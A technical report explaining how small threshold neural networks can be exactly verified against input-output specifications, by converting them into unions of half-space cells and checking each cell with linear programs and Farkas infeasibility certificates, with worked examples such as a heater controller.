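# Exact geometric verification of small neural networks against input-output specifications

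## Threshold networks and what it means to certify them

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or pixel brightnesses, passes them through layers of simple units, and returns another list of numbers. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about such functions, for instance that a controller never gives a certain command while its sensors read within a certain range. This is hard because the range contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can run the network on all of them.

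Threshold networks are an old and simple kind of neural network in which every unit outputs 1 or 0, depending on which side of a flat boundary its input falls. The inputs that make the whole network output 1 form a region with flat sides, so a claim about the network can be restated as a claim about that region and settled exactly with standard methods for linear inequalities. Most engineers today train networks with other units, above all the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive totals through unchanged. But threshold networks are still the easiest place to see how an exact proof about a network works.

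### Units, layers and networks

A threshold unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs 1 if the total reaches zero and 0 if it does not. With inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and constant b, the unit outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) traces this model to McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron, a classifier that learns its weights from examples, has the same form, so much of the older literature calls the unit a "perceptron" and the network a "multilayer perceptron". Definitions differ on the output when the total is exactly zero. Huchette and colleagues use a strict inequality, which gives 0. The difference affects only inputs on the boundary, but an exact proof has to specify which rule it uses, because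 a claim can hold everywhere except at a boundary point.

A layer is a group of units that all take the same inputs. The first layer outputs a list of 0s and 1s for each input, called that input's bit pattern. A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers in which each layer after the first takes only the outputs of the previous one. All layers except the last are hidden layers.

Take a small heater controller. It reads the room temperature t in degrees Celsius and the rate of change r in degrees per hour, which is negative when the room is cooling. Its hidden layer has three units:

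| Unit | Total | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18 − t | the room is at 18 degrees or colder |
| b | 22 − t | the room is at 22 degrees or colder |
| c | −r − 1 | the room is losing at least 1 degree an hour |

A single output unit reads these three bits and computes 2a + b + c − 2. The total is at least zero if a is 1 or if b and c are both 1. In either case the unit "fires", meaning it outputs 1, and the heater switches on.

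### Half-spaces and the sets they build

A first-layer unit fires on a half-space, which is the set of all points on one side of a hyperplane (a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three). A half-space is closed if it includes the hyperplane and open if it does not. Crespin (2013), in *Polyhedrons and Perceptrons Are Functionally Equivalent*, allows units that fire on either kind and points out that the complement of a closed half-space is open, and vice versa. The controller's unit a fires on the closed half-space t ≤ 18 and stays silent on its complement, the open half-space t > 18.

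A cell is an intersection of half-spaces and complements of half-spaces. Cells are convex, meaning that a cell contains the straight segment between any two of its points. They can be unbounded, and they can be flat. For example, the inequalities t ≥ 20 and t ≤ 20 together leave only the line t = 20. A specification can therefore apply to a single temperature as well as to a range.

A polyhedral set is any set built from finitely many half-spaces by union, intersection and complement. It need not be convex. For example, the controller fires at 18 degrees with the room warming by 5 degrees an hour, and at 22 degrees with the room cooling by 1 degree an hour, but it does not fire halfway between these inputs, at 20 degrees and warming by 2 degrees an hour. Polyhedral sets can also have holes or consist of separate pieces. Crespin shows that, given enough input dimensions, they can match the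 connectivity of any finite CW complex, a very broad class of shapes built from balls of different dimensions.

The vocabulary varies between authors, which causes confusion. Crespin uses "polyhedron" in the wide sense, for what this report calls a polyhedral set. *Exact Classification With Two-Layered Perceptrons* (1992), by Aarts, Zwietering and Wessels, uses "polyhedron" only for an intersection of closed half-spaces, which is always convex, and "pseudo-polyhedron" for an intersection that may also include open half-spaces.

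### Specifications and the two properties

A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A network N meets it if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) pose the verification problem in this form in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. For simplicity, they take X to be a convex set defined by linear inequalities, and Y to be either a set of that kind or the complement of one. A finite union of sets of the kind allowed for X can approximate any closed and bounded region arbitrarily closely, so the restriction on X is not very limiting.

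One of the two most important kinds of specification for threshold networks is the forbidden-region property, the claim that no input in X makes the network give a named output. For the heater, X might be all temperatures from 23 to 30 degrees with a rate of change between −5 and 5 degrees an hour, and the named output might be 1, so that the claim is that the heater never switches on in a warm room. This claim holds because the network fires only at 22 degrees or less. If X starts at 20 degrees instead, the claim fails, and the input t = 21, r = −2 is a counterexample.

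A bounded-output property is the claim that the output stays within stated limits for every input in X. It makes sense when the network's last step is a weighted sum of bits, called a score, with no threshold after it. Suppose a hospital monitor adds 3 points if a patient's temperature is 39 degrees or more, 3 points if it is 35 degrees or less, and 1 point if the heart rate is 120 or more. The specification might be that the score never exceeds 4.

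*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives practical examples of the same form. A network that steers a robot in a plant must not exceed a speed limit, which is a bound on the output. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the network should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left, so every other command is forbidden for those inputs. The most studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Liu and colleagues write it this way too, with X as the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input. If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, X is a box, which linear inequalities can describe.

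Each of these specifications covers only part of what a network should do. Albarghouthi contrasts them with functional correctness, which requires a program to compute exactly some function that can be written down mathematically. Nobody can write down the function "this picture shows a cat", so for such tasks people verify narrower properties instead. A proof that the hospital score stays at or below 4 therefore doesn't show that the score is medically sensible.

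### Linear programs

Checking these properties reduces to solving linear programs. A linear program is the problem of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, or the best such point for a linear objective such as lowest cost. If no point satisfies all the inequalities, the program is infeasible.

The hospital score shows how infeasibility can prove a bound. The score can exceed 4 only if both 3-point units fire, since one of them plus the heart-rate unit gives exactly 4. A violation would thus need a temperature T with T − 39 ≥ 0 and 35 − T ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities cancels T and leaves −4 ≥ 0, which is false, so no such temperature exists and the bound holds for every patient. This sum is a small infeasibility certificate, which anyone can check by hand without trusting the software that found it.

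### Testing, bounding and exact verification

The usual way to gain confidence in a network is to run it on many inputs. One failure proves that the network violates the property, but a run without failures does not prove that the property holds, because the inputs between the samples remain unchecked. Suppose a fault made the heater switch on in a band one thousandth of a degree wide, somewhere in a ten-degree range where it should stay off. A thousand test temperatures drawn uniformly at random from that range would all miss the band about nine times in ten. Sampling on a fine grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 100 values for each of ten inputs, the grid has 10²⁰ points and still leaves gaps between them.

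Bounding methods account for every input by reasoning about all of them together, but they lose some precision. The crudest one treats each unit of the hospital monitor separately. Each bit lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 7. This proves that the score never exceeds 7, but it cannot determine whether the score stays within a limit of 4, because it ignores that a patient cannot have a fever and hypothermia together.

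Liu and colleagues describe methods that compute a set containing every output the network can produce, and usually some others. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. If it does not, the outputs outside Y may be ones that no input produces. Such a method is sound, because it reports that a property holds only when it does, but it is incomplete, because it may return "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist. Albarghouthi calls this approach approximate verification.

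Exact verification always ends, either with a proof that the property holds or with an input that violates it. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, it is sound, complete and terminating. All the algorithms in their survey are sound and terminating, but only some are complete, because the approximations that make a method fast tend to make it incomplete. The argument about the hospital score was exact because it identified the only bit patterns that could break the bound and showed that no input produces them. If the limit had been 3, the same reasoning would have produced a counterexample, such as a patient at 40 degrees with a heart rate of 130.

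"Exact" here means exact in real-number arithmetic. Computers round their results, and the survey by Liu and colleagues does not cover how rounding affects the algorithms.

### Where the idea comes from

The geometric picture is older than the interest in verification. Lippmann (1987), in *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets*, discussed the decision regions that layered perceptrons can draw, including those for the exclusive-or problem, where the output should be high if exactly one of two inputs is high. No straight line separates the two classes, so no single threshold unit can solve it. Reed and Marks (1999), in *MLP Representational Capabilities*, restate his account of how further layers help. The first layer cuts the input space into half-spaces, the second intersects them into convex regions, and the output unit joins those regions into any flat-sided shape, including one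 made of separate pieces.

A network with a single hidden layer can recognise some sets that are not convex, although Lippmann, as Aarts and colleagues report, held that it could not. Several authors soon drew counterexamples by hand, and Reed and Marks show one with eight hidden units that recognises a square ring. The heater controller has only three hidden units, and its firing region is also not convex. Aarts and colleagues then proved that networks with one hidden layer can recognise more than Lippmann thought, but less than networks with two can. They had already shown in a 1991 article that networks with two or more hidden layers recognise exactly the finite unions of convex sets built from open and closed half-spaces.

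Crespin, a mathematician at the Universidad Central de Venezuela, worked on the same equivalence in a series of preprints that began in late 1995 and led to his 2013 paper. He names Lippmann's article as the earliest source he knows and allows that older ones may exist. He does not cite Aarts and colleagues. He was therefore not the first to establish the equivalence itself, but his paper defines its terms carefully and gives an explicit recipe for turning a written-out polyhedral set into a network and back.

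He wanted to eliminate training. Given sets of data points to tell apart, he would calculate a polyhedral set that fits them and read the network's weights directly off it. He calls this "considerably simpler and more efficient" than backpropagation, the standard training method, and mentions software tests, but the paper reports no measurements to support the comparison. The paper does not discuss certification.

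That use is a short inference from Crespin's theorems. If the network outputs 1 on a polyhedral set K and nowhere else, then it never fires in X if and only if K and X have no point in common. Linear programs can decide this when half-spaces describe both sets. However, Crespin warns that working out K from an arbitrary network runs into intractability, and that the translation is immediate only for networks already laid out as a union of cells.

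### A description people can read

Writing out all of K helps a person understand the network, whereas certification only has to answer one question and can stop at the first counterexample. Each cell of K can be read as a rule that the network fires if certain inequalities hold. Crespin notes in passing that his polyhedral sets are "amenable to rule extraction". The heater has only two rules. It switches on at 18 degrees or below, and also at 22 degrees or below if the room is losing at least a degree an hour. These rules reproduce the controller's behaviour on every possible input, which an explanation fitted to a sample of its decisions is not guaranteed to do.

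An engineer can also use such a list to find behavior that nobody thought to cover in a specification. The rule for 18 degrees does not depend on the rate of change, so the heater runs at 17 degrees even if the room is already warming by 10 degrees an hour. An engineer might well consider that a flaw, but a proof that the heater stays off above 23 degrees would not reveal it.

How well a person can understand a network's exact rules depends on the network. Two rules about temperature are easier to understand than ten thousand, and a single inequality over several hundred pixel brightnesses may mean nothing to a reader, however exact it is. ReLU networks can in principle be interpreted piece by piece, but Huchette and colleagues are similarly cautious about them, writing that researchers are "only beginning to answer" the questions this raises.

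## How a threshold network becomes a union or an intersection of half-space regions

In a threshold network, every layer after the first receives only bits. Crespin uses little more than this fact to prove that the region where a network outputs 1 always consists of cells.

A small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can illustrate the whole argument. Its hidden layer has four units:

| Unit | Total | Half-space on which it fires |
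|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | H₁: x₁ ≥ 0 |
| 2 | x₂ | H₂: x₂ ≥ 0 |
| 3 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | H₃: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |
| 4 | x₁ − 3 | H₄: x₁ ≥ 3 |

The output unit takes the four bits b₁, …, b₄ and fires when

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + 3b₄ − 5/2 ≥ 0.

If b₄ is 1, the total is at least 1/2 and the unit fires. If b₄ is 0, the unit fires only when the other three bits are all 1. The network therefore outputs 1 on (H₁ and H₂ and H₃) or H₄. This region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), together with every point on or to the right of the line x₁ = 3.

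### From bit patterns to cells

An input produces the bit pattern b exactly when, for every i, it lies in Hᵢ if bᵢ is 1 and in the complement of Hᵢ if bᵢ is 0. The inputs that satisfy all of these conditions form a cell. In the example, the pattern 1000 requires x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ < 3, which describes a triangle below the horizontal axis, between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 3.

Every input produces exactly one pattern, so the cells of different patterns do not overlap, and together they cover the whole input space. The layers after the first compute some function g that turns a pattern into 0 or 1. Two inputs with the same pattern look identical to these layers, so the network's output is constant on each cell. Let B be the set of patterns for which g gives 1. Then the region where the network outputs 1 is

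K = the union, over all b in B, of the cell of b.

This is Crespin's Theorem 1. The proof makes no assumption about g, so the theorem holds for any number of later layers. It also holds for any mixture of open and closed half-spaces in the first layer. If a network has several outputs, the theorem applies to each one separately.

B may contain patterns that no input produces. Their cells are empty, so they add nothing to the union. Four bits allow 16 patterns, and the output unit of the example accepts nine of them: the eight with b₄ = 1, and 1110. But only ten of the 16 patterns occur:

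| Pattern b₁b₂b₃b₄ | An input that produces it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1101 | (4, 1) | 1 |
| 1011 | (4, −3) | 1 |
| 1001 | (4, −1) | 1 |
| 1100 | (1, 3) | 0 |
| 1010 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 1000 | (2.8, −0.2) | 0 |
| 0110 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 0100 | (−1, 4) | 0 |
| 0010 | (−1, −1) | 0 |

Of the six missing patterns, four have b₁ = 0 and b₄ = 1, which would require x₁ to be both negative and at least 3. The pattern 0000 would require x₁ and x₂ to be negative with a sum above 2. The pattern 1111 would require x₁ − 3 ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and adding these three inequalities gives −1 ≥ 0. Five of the nine accepted patterns are therefore impossible, so the region where the network outputs 1 consists of four cells.

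### Merging cells into rules

The four-cell description of the region can be simplified. The patterns 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third bit, so their union is a single cell without the third condition: x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 and x₁ ≥ 3. The cell for 1111 is empty, so it can be added to the union without changing it and merged with 1101 to give x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ 3. These two results differ only in the condition on x₂, so they merge into x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ 3, which is equivalent to x₁ ≥ 3.

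The remaining cell, 1110, also has a superfluous condition. It requires x₁ < 3, but x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 already force x₁ to be at most 2. So the network outputs 1 if and only if one of two rules applies:

- x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2
- x₁ ≥ 3

The impossible patterns helped to shorten the list. Logic designers call such patterns "don't cares" because a simplified formula may give either output on them. *TT-Sparse* (2026), which presents a method for learning models made of short rules, also treats every combination missing from the training data as a don't care. This makes the rules even shorter, but it guarantees agreement only on combinations in that data, and new ones may turn up later. For a claim about all inputs, only patterns that no input can produce may count as don't cares.

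### From cells back to a network

Theorem 1 turns a network into a set. Crespin also does the reverse, building a network from a polyhedral set written as a union of cells. This way of writing the set is called disjunctive normal form, or DNF ("disjunction" means "or"). The network uses two kinds of threshold unit, one that computes AND and one that computes OR.

An AND unit has a list I₁ of bits that must be 1 and a list I₀ of bits that must be 0, with no bit on both lists. Writing |I₁| for the number of bits on the list I₁, the unit fires when

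(sum of the bits in I₁) − (sum of the bits in I₀) − |I₁| + 1/2 ≥ 0.

If every bit has its required value, the first sum equals |I₁|, the second is 0, and the total is 1/2. Each wrong bit lowers the total by 1, so even one wrong bit brings it to −1/2 and the unit does not fire. When the bits come from the first layer, the unit fires on exactly one cell.

An OR unit fires if at least one bit has its required value, which happens when

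(sum of the bits in I₁) − (sum of the bits in I₀) + |I₀| − 1/2 ≥ 0.

Here |I₀| minus the second sum is the number of bits in I₀ that are 0. The total is therefore the number of bits with the required value, minus 1/2. This unit fires on a clause, which is a union of half-spaces and complements of half-spaces. (For the special case in which the unit looks only for 0s, Crespin's paper prints the two values the wrong way round, but its general formula is correct.)

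Neither total can be exactly zero when the inputs are bits, so these units behave the same with "≥" or ">". The choice matters only in the first layer.

A DNF network has a first layer for the half-spaces, a second layer with one AND unit per cell, and a single OR unit at the end. In the example, the AND units compute b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 5/2 and b₄ − 1/2. The OR unit computes c₁ + c₂ − 1/2, where c₁ and c₂ are the outputs of the AND units. This network has seven units and the original has five, but they give the same output on every input.

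The construction covers every polyhedral set, including those first described with nested complements, unions and intersections. Whether a point belongs to such a set depends only on its bit pattern, which shows which of the half-spaces contain it. The set is therefore a union of whole cells and has a DNF. Together with Theorem 1, this means that any threshold network with one output, however deep, has an equivalent three-layer network with the same first layer, a result Crespin summarises as "three layers suffice".

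### The same region as an intersection

One can also write any polyhedral set as an intersection of clauses, which is its conjunctive normal form, or CNF. For the example, distributing "or" over "and" gives

(H₁ or H₄) and (H₂ or H₄) and (H₃ or H₄).

Every point with x₁ ≥ 3 also has x₁ ≥ 0, so H₄ lies inside H₁, and the first clause is just H₁. The CNF is therefore

H₁ and (H₂ or H₄) and (H₃ or H₄).

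In the corresponding CNF network, the OR units feed into a final AND unit. The OR units compute b₁ − 1/2, b₂ + b₄ − 1/2 and b₃ + b₄ − 1/2, and the AND unit adds their three outputs and subtracts 5/2. For example, the input (1, 3) has pattern 1100, which satisfies the first two clauses but not the last. The AND unit therefore computes 2 − 5/2 = −1/2, and the network outputs 0.

The two forms are useful for different questions. Each cell of the DNF is a sufficient reason for the output 1, whereas each clause of the CNF is a requirement that the input has to meet. An input that fails any one clause gets the output 0. Since the complement of a clause is a cell, the CNF also yields a list of the cells on which the example network outputs 0:

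- x₁ < 0
- x₂ < 0 and x₁ < 3
- x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ < 3

To prove that the output is never 1 in some input region, one compares that region with the cells of the DNF. To prove that the output is never 0, one uses the complements of the clauses.

Converting between the forms can make the expression exponentially larger. If a CNF has q clauses and each is a union of two half-spaces, multiplying it out gives one intersection for each way of choosing a half-space from every clause, or 2^q in total. Twenty such clauses produce more than a million intersections before any simplification.

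### What the later layers can and cannot do

Crespin's proof treats everything after the first layer as a single function g. *Neural Networks with Linear Threshold Activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) examines the layers one at a time. Suppose the units of one layer fire on the sets Y₁, …, Yₘ. A unit in the next layer receives m bits and fires on some patterns of these bits. Each pattern corresponds to a piece of the input space, which is the intersection of the Y's whose bits are 1 with the complements of the rest. Because the unit can only compare a weighted sum of the bits with a constant, some collections of patterns are impossible. Khalife, Cheng and Basu call a collection linearly separable if some choice of weights and constant gives a positive total on exactly the patterns in the collection. They prove that a unit can fire on exactly the set X if and only if X is the union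 of the pieces corresponding to a linearly separable collection.

The nine patterns that the example's output unit accepts form such a collection, as its weights 1, 1, 1, 3 and constant −5/2 show. One unit can therefore replace the two AND units and the OR unit.

The collection {00, 11} of two-bit patterns is not linearly separable. With weights α₁ and α₂ and constant β, accepting 00 and 11 requires β > 0 and α₁ + α₂ + β > 0. Rejecting 10 and 01 requires α₁ + β ≤ 0 and α₂ + β ≤ 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives α₁ + α₂ + 2β > 0, and adding the last two gives α₁ + α₂ + 2β ≤ 0, a contradiction. For any collection of patterns, linear programming can check whether the corresponding inequalities have a solution.

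Later layers therefore cannot create new boundaries. The boundary of any union, intersection or complement of the sets Y₁, …, Yₘ lies within the boundaries of those sets. Applying this layer by layer, Khalife and colleagues conclude that every boundary in the network lies on the hyperplanes of the first layer. The output of the example can change only on the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ = 3, even with more layers. Later layers can, however, remove parts of a boundary. In the example, the output changes across the line x₂ = 0 only between (0, 0) and (2, 0).

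After the first layer, each unit's inputs are bits. Because m bits have only finitely many patterns, one can change a unit's weights slightly without changing any of its outputs. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) cites a theorem by Muroga that integer weights of size at most 2 to a power proportional to m log m are enough for any threshold unit with m input bits. An exact analysis can therefore use whole-number weights from the second layer on. The same is not true of the first layer, because its inputs are real numbers and tilting a hyperplane changes the output for some of them.

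### How many layers and how many units

Khalife and colleagues prove that two hidden layers can represent every piecewise constant function, that is, every function that is constant on each of finitely many convex, flat-sided pieces. This agrees with Crespin's three layers, because he counts the output unit as a layer and they count only hidden layers.

The constructions still differ in the last step. Crespin's network ends in a threshold unit and can output only 0 or 1, whereas theirs ends in a weighted sum with no threshold, like the hospital score, and can output any of finitely many numbers. The second hidden layer detects which piece contains the input, and the final sum multiplies each detector's output by the function's value on that piece. Two detectors would both output 1 on an edge shared by neighbouring pieces, so the construction adds units for the edges and corners and subtracts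 the surplus. In the example, the triangle and the half-plane x₁ ≥ 3 do not touch, so the sum c₁ + c₂ is already 0 or 1 everywhere and the final threshold is unnecessary.

Under the strict rule, a unit fires only when its total exceeds zero, so each first-layer unit fires on an open half-space. A network can still recognise a region that includes its boundary if each first-layer unit detects a violation of one inequality and a second-layer unit fires when there are no violations. This takes m + 1 units for a region defined by m inequalities.

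One hidden layer is enough for functions of a single input, but not for functions of two or more. The counterexample of Khalife, Cheng and Basu is the function that equals 1 on the unit square and 0 elsewhere. With one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of units that each fire on a half-plane, so the sum jumps by a unit's weight when an input crosses that unit's line anywhere along its length. The square's function jumps by 1 across each side of the square but does not jump across the same line beyond the corners, so no single weight can produce the right jump along the whole line.

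This argument depends on the output being a plain sum. With a threshold output, one hidden layer is enough to recognise the square, because four units can test the four sides and an AND unit can combine them. Some other regions still need a second hidden layer. *Multilayer neural networks* (Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy, 1996) gives the example of the "four-quadrant" function, which generalises exclusive-or. One version outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. When an input crosses the line x₁ = 0 from left to right above the horizontal axis, the output has to change from 0 to 1, so the unit for this line needs a positive weight. Below the axis, the output has to change from 1 to 0, so the same weight has to be negative. Extra hidden units do not resolve the conflict, since one can choose crossing points that avoid their lines.

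For other regions, though, extra first-layer units can make the second hidden layer unnecessary, as Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy report from earlier work. They described it as an open problem to fully characterise the regions that one hidden layer can recognise.

Khalife and colleagues also bound the number of units. Their bounds depend on how many pieces the function has when one divides the input space as economically as possible into convex pieces that meet along whole faces. Let s be the number of pieces of every dimension, so that in the plane it includes areas, edges and corners, and let p be the number of full-dimensional pieces alone. Two hidden layers then need

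- at most 3s units to represent the function exactly,
- at most 3(ep/(n+1))^(n+1) units to do so, in terms of p and the number of inputs n, if p is at least n + 1 (here e ≈ 2.718),
- at most p(p+1)/2 + 1 units if errors on the boundaries, which have zero volume, do not matter.

For the unit square, these bounds are much larger than necessary. The area outside the square splits into four convex pieces, so p is 5. Counting the eight edges and four corners, s is 17. The three bounds are then 51, about 279 and 16 units, while the direct construction uses five. But some functions need many units. A staircase function with m levels has m − 1 parallel boundaries. Later layers cannot create boundaries, so the first layer must contain at least m − 1 units.

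The third bound is of little use for an exact proof, which has to hold on the boundaries too.

### When the conversion is out of reach

Crespin warns that computing the DNF can be intractable for a general network or for a polyhedral set whose description is not yet in DNF. He advises building networks in DNF or CNF from the start, which does not help anyone analysing a network that someone else has trained.

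Converting a threshold network to DNF by running its later layers on every possible bit pattern takes 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵, for a first layer of 50 units. A cleverer procedure might avoid most of these runs, but there is good reason to doubt that any procedure is fast for all networks. Crespin does not prove that the conversion is hard, but *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a threshold network with bit inputs ever outputs 1, even with one hidden layer. A fast conversion to DNF would give a fast way to decide this, since one could then test whether any of the resulting cells is non-empty. It would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The same reasoning applies to real inputs, because a layer of units "xᵢ ≥ 0" in front of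 the network can turn them into bits.

For some networks the answer itself is long, and no algorithm can avoid that difficulty. Khalife, Cheng and Basu point out that a network with a number of units proportional to n can compute the function that outputs 1 when the product of its n inputs is positive. When no input is zero, the first layer can record which inputs are negative. In the next layer, the jth unit, with output Tⱼ, fires if at least j inputs are negative, for j from 1 to n. The sum 1 − T₁ + T₂ − T₃ + … is then 1 if the number of negative inputs is even and 0 if it is odd.

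Any DNF of this function has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ cells, even after merging. With 20 inputs, that is 524,288 rules. The product is positive on 2ⁿ⁻¹ separate regions, one for every way of making an even number of inputs negative, and any path between two of these regions passes through a point where the product is zero. A cell is convex, so it contains the straight path between any two of its points and must lie within a single region. The CNF is no shorter, because the regions where the product is negative are arranged in the same way.

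### When the rules are short enough to read

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) lists desirable properties of a set of rules that describes a network. The rules should be correct, determine the output for every input, be few and short, and be findable by an efficient algorithm. A DNF is guaranteed to be correct, and it determines every output if one adds "otherwise 0", but it is not guaranteed to be short or efficient to find.

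Even a single unit can have a long list of rules. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu give the example of a unit with five bits as inputs that fires when

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 0.4x₄ + 0.4x₅ ≥ 0.8.

The unit outputs 1 when at least two of the five bits are 1. The DNF for this condition needs ten terms, one for each pair of bits, while the counting rule "at least two of the five" is much shorter. The extraction algorithm therefore looks first for a counting rule or a chain of if-then-else decisions. If it finds neither, it splits the unit into two cases according to the bit with the largest weight.

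The algorithm is exact, but it does not always find a short description when one exists. For weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10, 1 and a threshold of 29, the unit fires when at least three of the first six bits are 1, and the seventh bit never matters. The algorithm tests for counting rules only over all the remaining bits, so it misses this rule and returns a nested formula several lines long. In the worst case, its output grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Combining the formulas of several layers can make them much more complicated still.

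A prime implicant is a rule that becomes wrong if any of its conditions is removed. *TT-Sparse* cites the result that a threshold unit with k bits as inputs has at most C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) prime implicants, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of k. With five inputs the limit is 10, which a "two out of five" unit reaches. With 20 inputs it is 184,756.

Trained units can stay well below the limit. For units with six inputs, where the limit is 20, the same paper reports an average of 5.7 rules with 19.2 conditions in total. Treating input combinations absent from the training data as don't cares reduced this to 2.8 rules with 7.1 conditions, but the reduced rules may not match the unit on those combinations. The units come from a model designed to produce short rules, so these figures don't show how many rules networks trained in the usual way would need.

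A rule's readability also depends on its individual conditions. Wurm distinguishes "propositional" rules, in which each condition limits one input, from "oblique" rules, in which a condition can be any half-space. In the example network, x₁ ≥ 3 is a propositional condition. The oblique condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 makes sense if the two inputs are, say, amounts of money, but much less sense if one is a temperature and the other a heart rate.

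*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) gives an example where every condition is of the simpler kind. For one dataset, the learned model consists of three rules built from thresholds on five features. One rule assigns an input to the target class if feature 2 is above about 197.3 and feature 3 is above about −13.1. The rule is easy to read, but its meaning depends on facts outside the model. If feature 3 cannot be negative, the second condition always holds, and the rule reduces to a single threshold on feature 2.

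## Checking forbidden regions and output bounds with linear programs

A computer can check a property against each rule in turn by solving a linear program, so a list of rules that is too long to read can still support a proof.

### One linear program per cell or clause

Let K again be the set on which the network outputs 1, and suppose that linear inequalities describe the input region X. The network never outputs 1 on X if K and X have no point in common. When K is a union of cells, we can check this by solving one linear program per cell, with the cell's inequalities and those of X as constraints. If every program is infeasible, the property holds. If one is feasible, its solution is an input in X on which the network outputs 1, and the check can stop.

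Checking the property "always 1 on X" uses the CNF. The property holds exactly when X does not intersect the complement of any clause. Each complement is a cell, so the check takes one linear program per clause.

Neither check needs the shortest possible list of cells, and the cells may overlap. For the network with four hidden units from the previous section, the DNF has four cells before merging and two after. Both versions give the same answers, but the merged one needs half as many linear programs.

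That network outputs 1 on the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and on the half-plane H₄, where x₁ ≥ 3. Let X be the rectangle [2.2, 2.8] × [0, 1], which lies in the gap between them. A point in both the triangle and X would have to satisfy

- 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, from the triangle
- x₂ ≥ 0, from the triangle
- x₁ − 2.2 ≥ 0, from X

These add up to −0.2 ≥ 0, which is false. A point in both H₄ and X would have to satisfy x₁ − 3 ≥ 0 and 2.8 − x₁ ≥ 0, which also add up to −0.2 ≥ 0. The two sums prove that the network never outputs 1 in the rectangle.

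These sums use only two facts about X, x₁ ≥ 2.2 and x₁ ≤ 2.8, so they prove the property for every value of x₂. With other constants, the same sums prove it for the whole strip between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 3.

If X is the wider rectangle [1.5, 2.8] × [0, 1], the proof for H₄ still works, but the program for the triangle is now feasible. One solution is the point (1.5, 0). Running the network on this point confirms that it is a counterexample. The bit pattern is 1110, the output unit's total is 3 − 5/2 = 1/2, and the output is 1.

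### Why a contradiction always has a short proof

It is no accident that a simple sum settled both cells. Farkas' lemma states that if a list of inequalities aᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 has no solution, then there are non-negative multipliers λᵢ for which

Σ λᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its λᵢ and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction that a negative number is at least zero. The multipliers are the infeasibility certificate. In the example they are 1, 1, 1 for the triangle, 1, 1 for H₄, and 0 for all the other inequalities.

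Such multipliers rule out a solution, since any solution would make the sum non-negative. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) builds a proof system for ReLU networks on certificates of this kind. The multipliers must be rational so that a checker can confirm the conditions in exact arithmetic.

Eliminating the variables one at a time shows why the multipliers always exist. Every inequality that contains x₂ sets either a lower or an upper limit on it, and a suitable x₂ exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit. In the triangle, the limits x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 2 − x₁ are compatible only if 2 − x₁ ≥ 0, which is the sum of the two inequalities. Eliminating x₁ in the same way, using x₁ ≥ 2.2, leaves −0.2 ≥ 0. In general, each step only adds earlier inequalities with positive multipliers, so a false inequality at the end is also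 such a combination of the original ones. Elimination is a slow way to find a certificate because the number of inequalities can grow rapidly at each step. Linear programming solvers can supply the multipliers when they find that a program is infeasible.

With m inputs, a contradiction needs at most m + 1 inequalities. Each inequality has m coefficients and a constant, so it is a vector of m + 1 numbers. If a certificate uses more than m + 1 of these vectors, they are linearly dependent, and one can shift their multipliers together without changing any of the sums. Shifting until one multiplier reaches zero removes an inequality from the proof, and repeating this leaves at most m + 1. The triangle's certificate uses three inequalities, the most that any certificate in two dimensions can need.

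Helly's theorem gives the same limit for all convex sets. If finitely many convex sets in m dimensions have no common point, then some m + 1 or fewer of them have none. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use it to speed up a verifier that guesses on-off patterns and tests each guess with a linear program. They treat X as a single condition that always applies. If a pattern of first-layer bits cannot occur in X, then at most m + 1 of its bits are enough to show this. To find these bits, their algorithm starts with the whole pattern and discards each bit that isn't needed for the contradiction.

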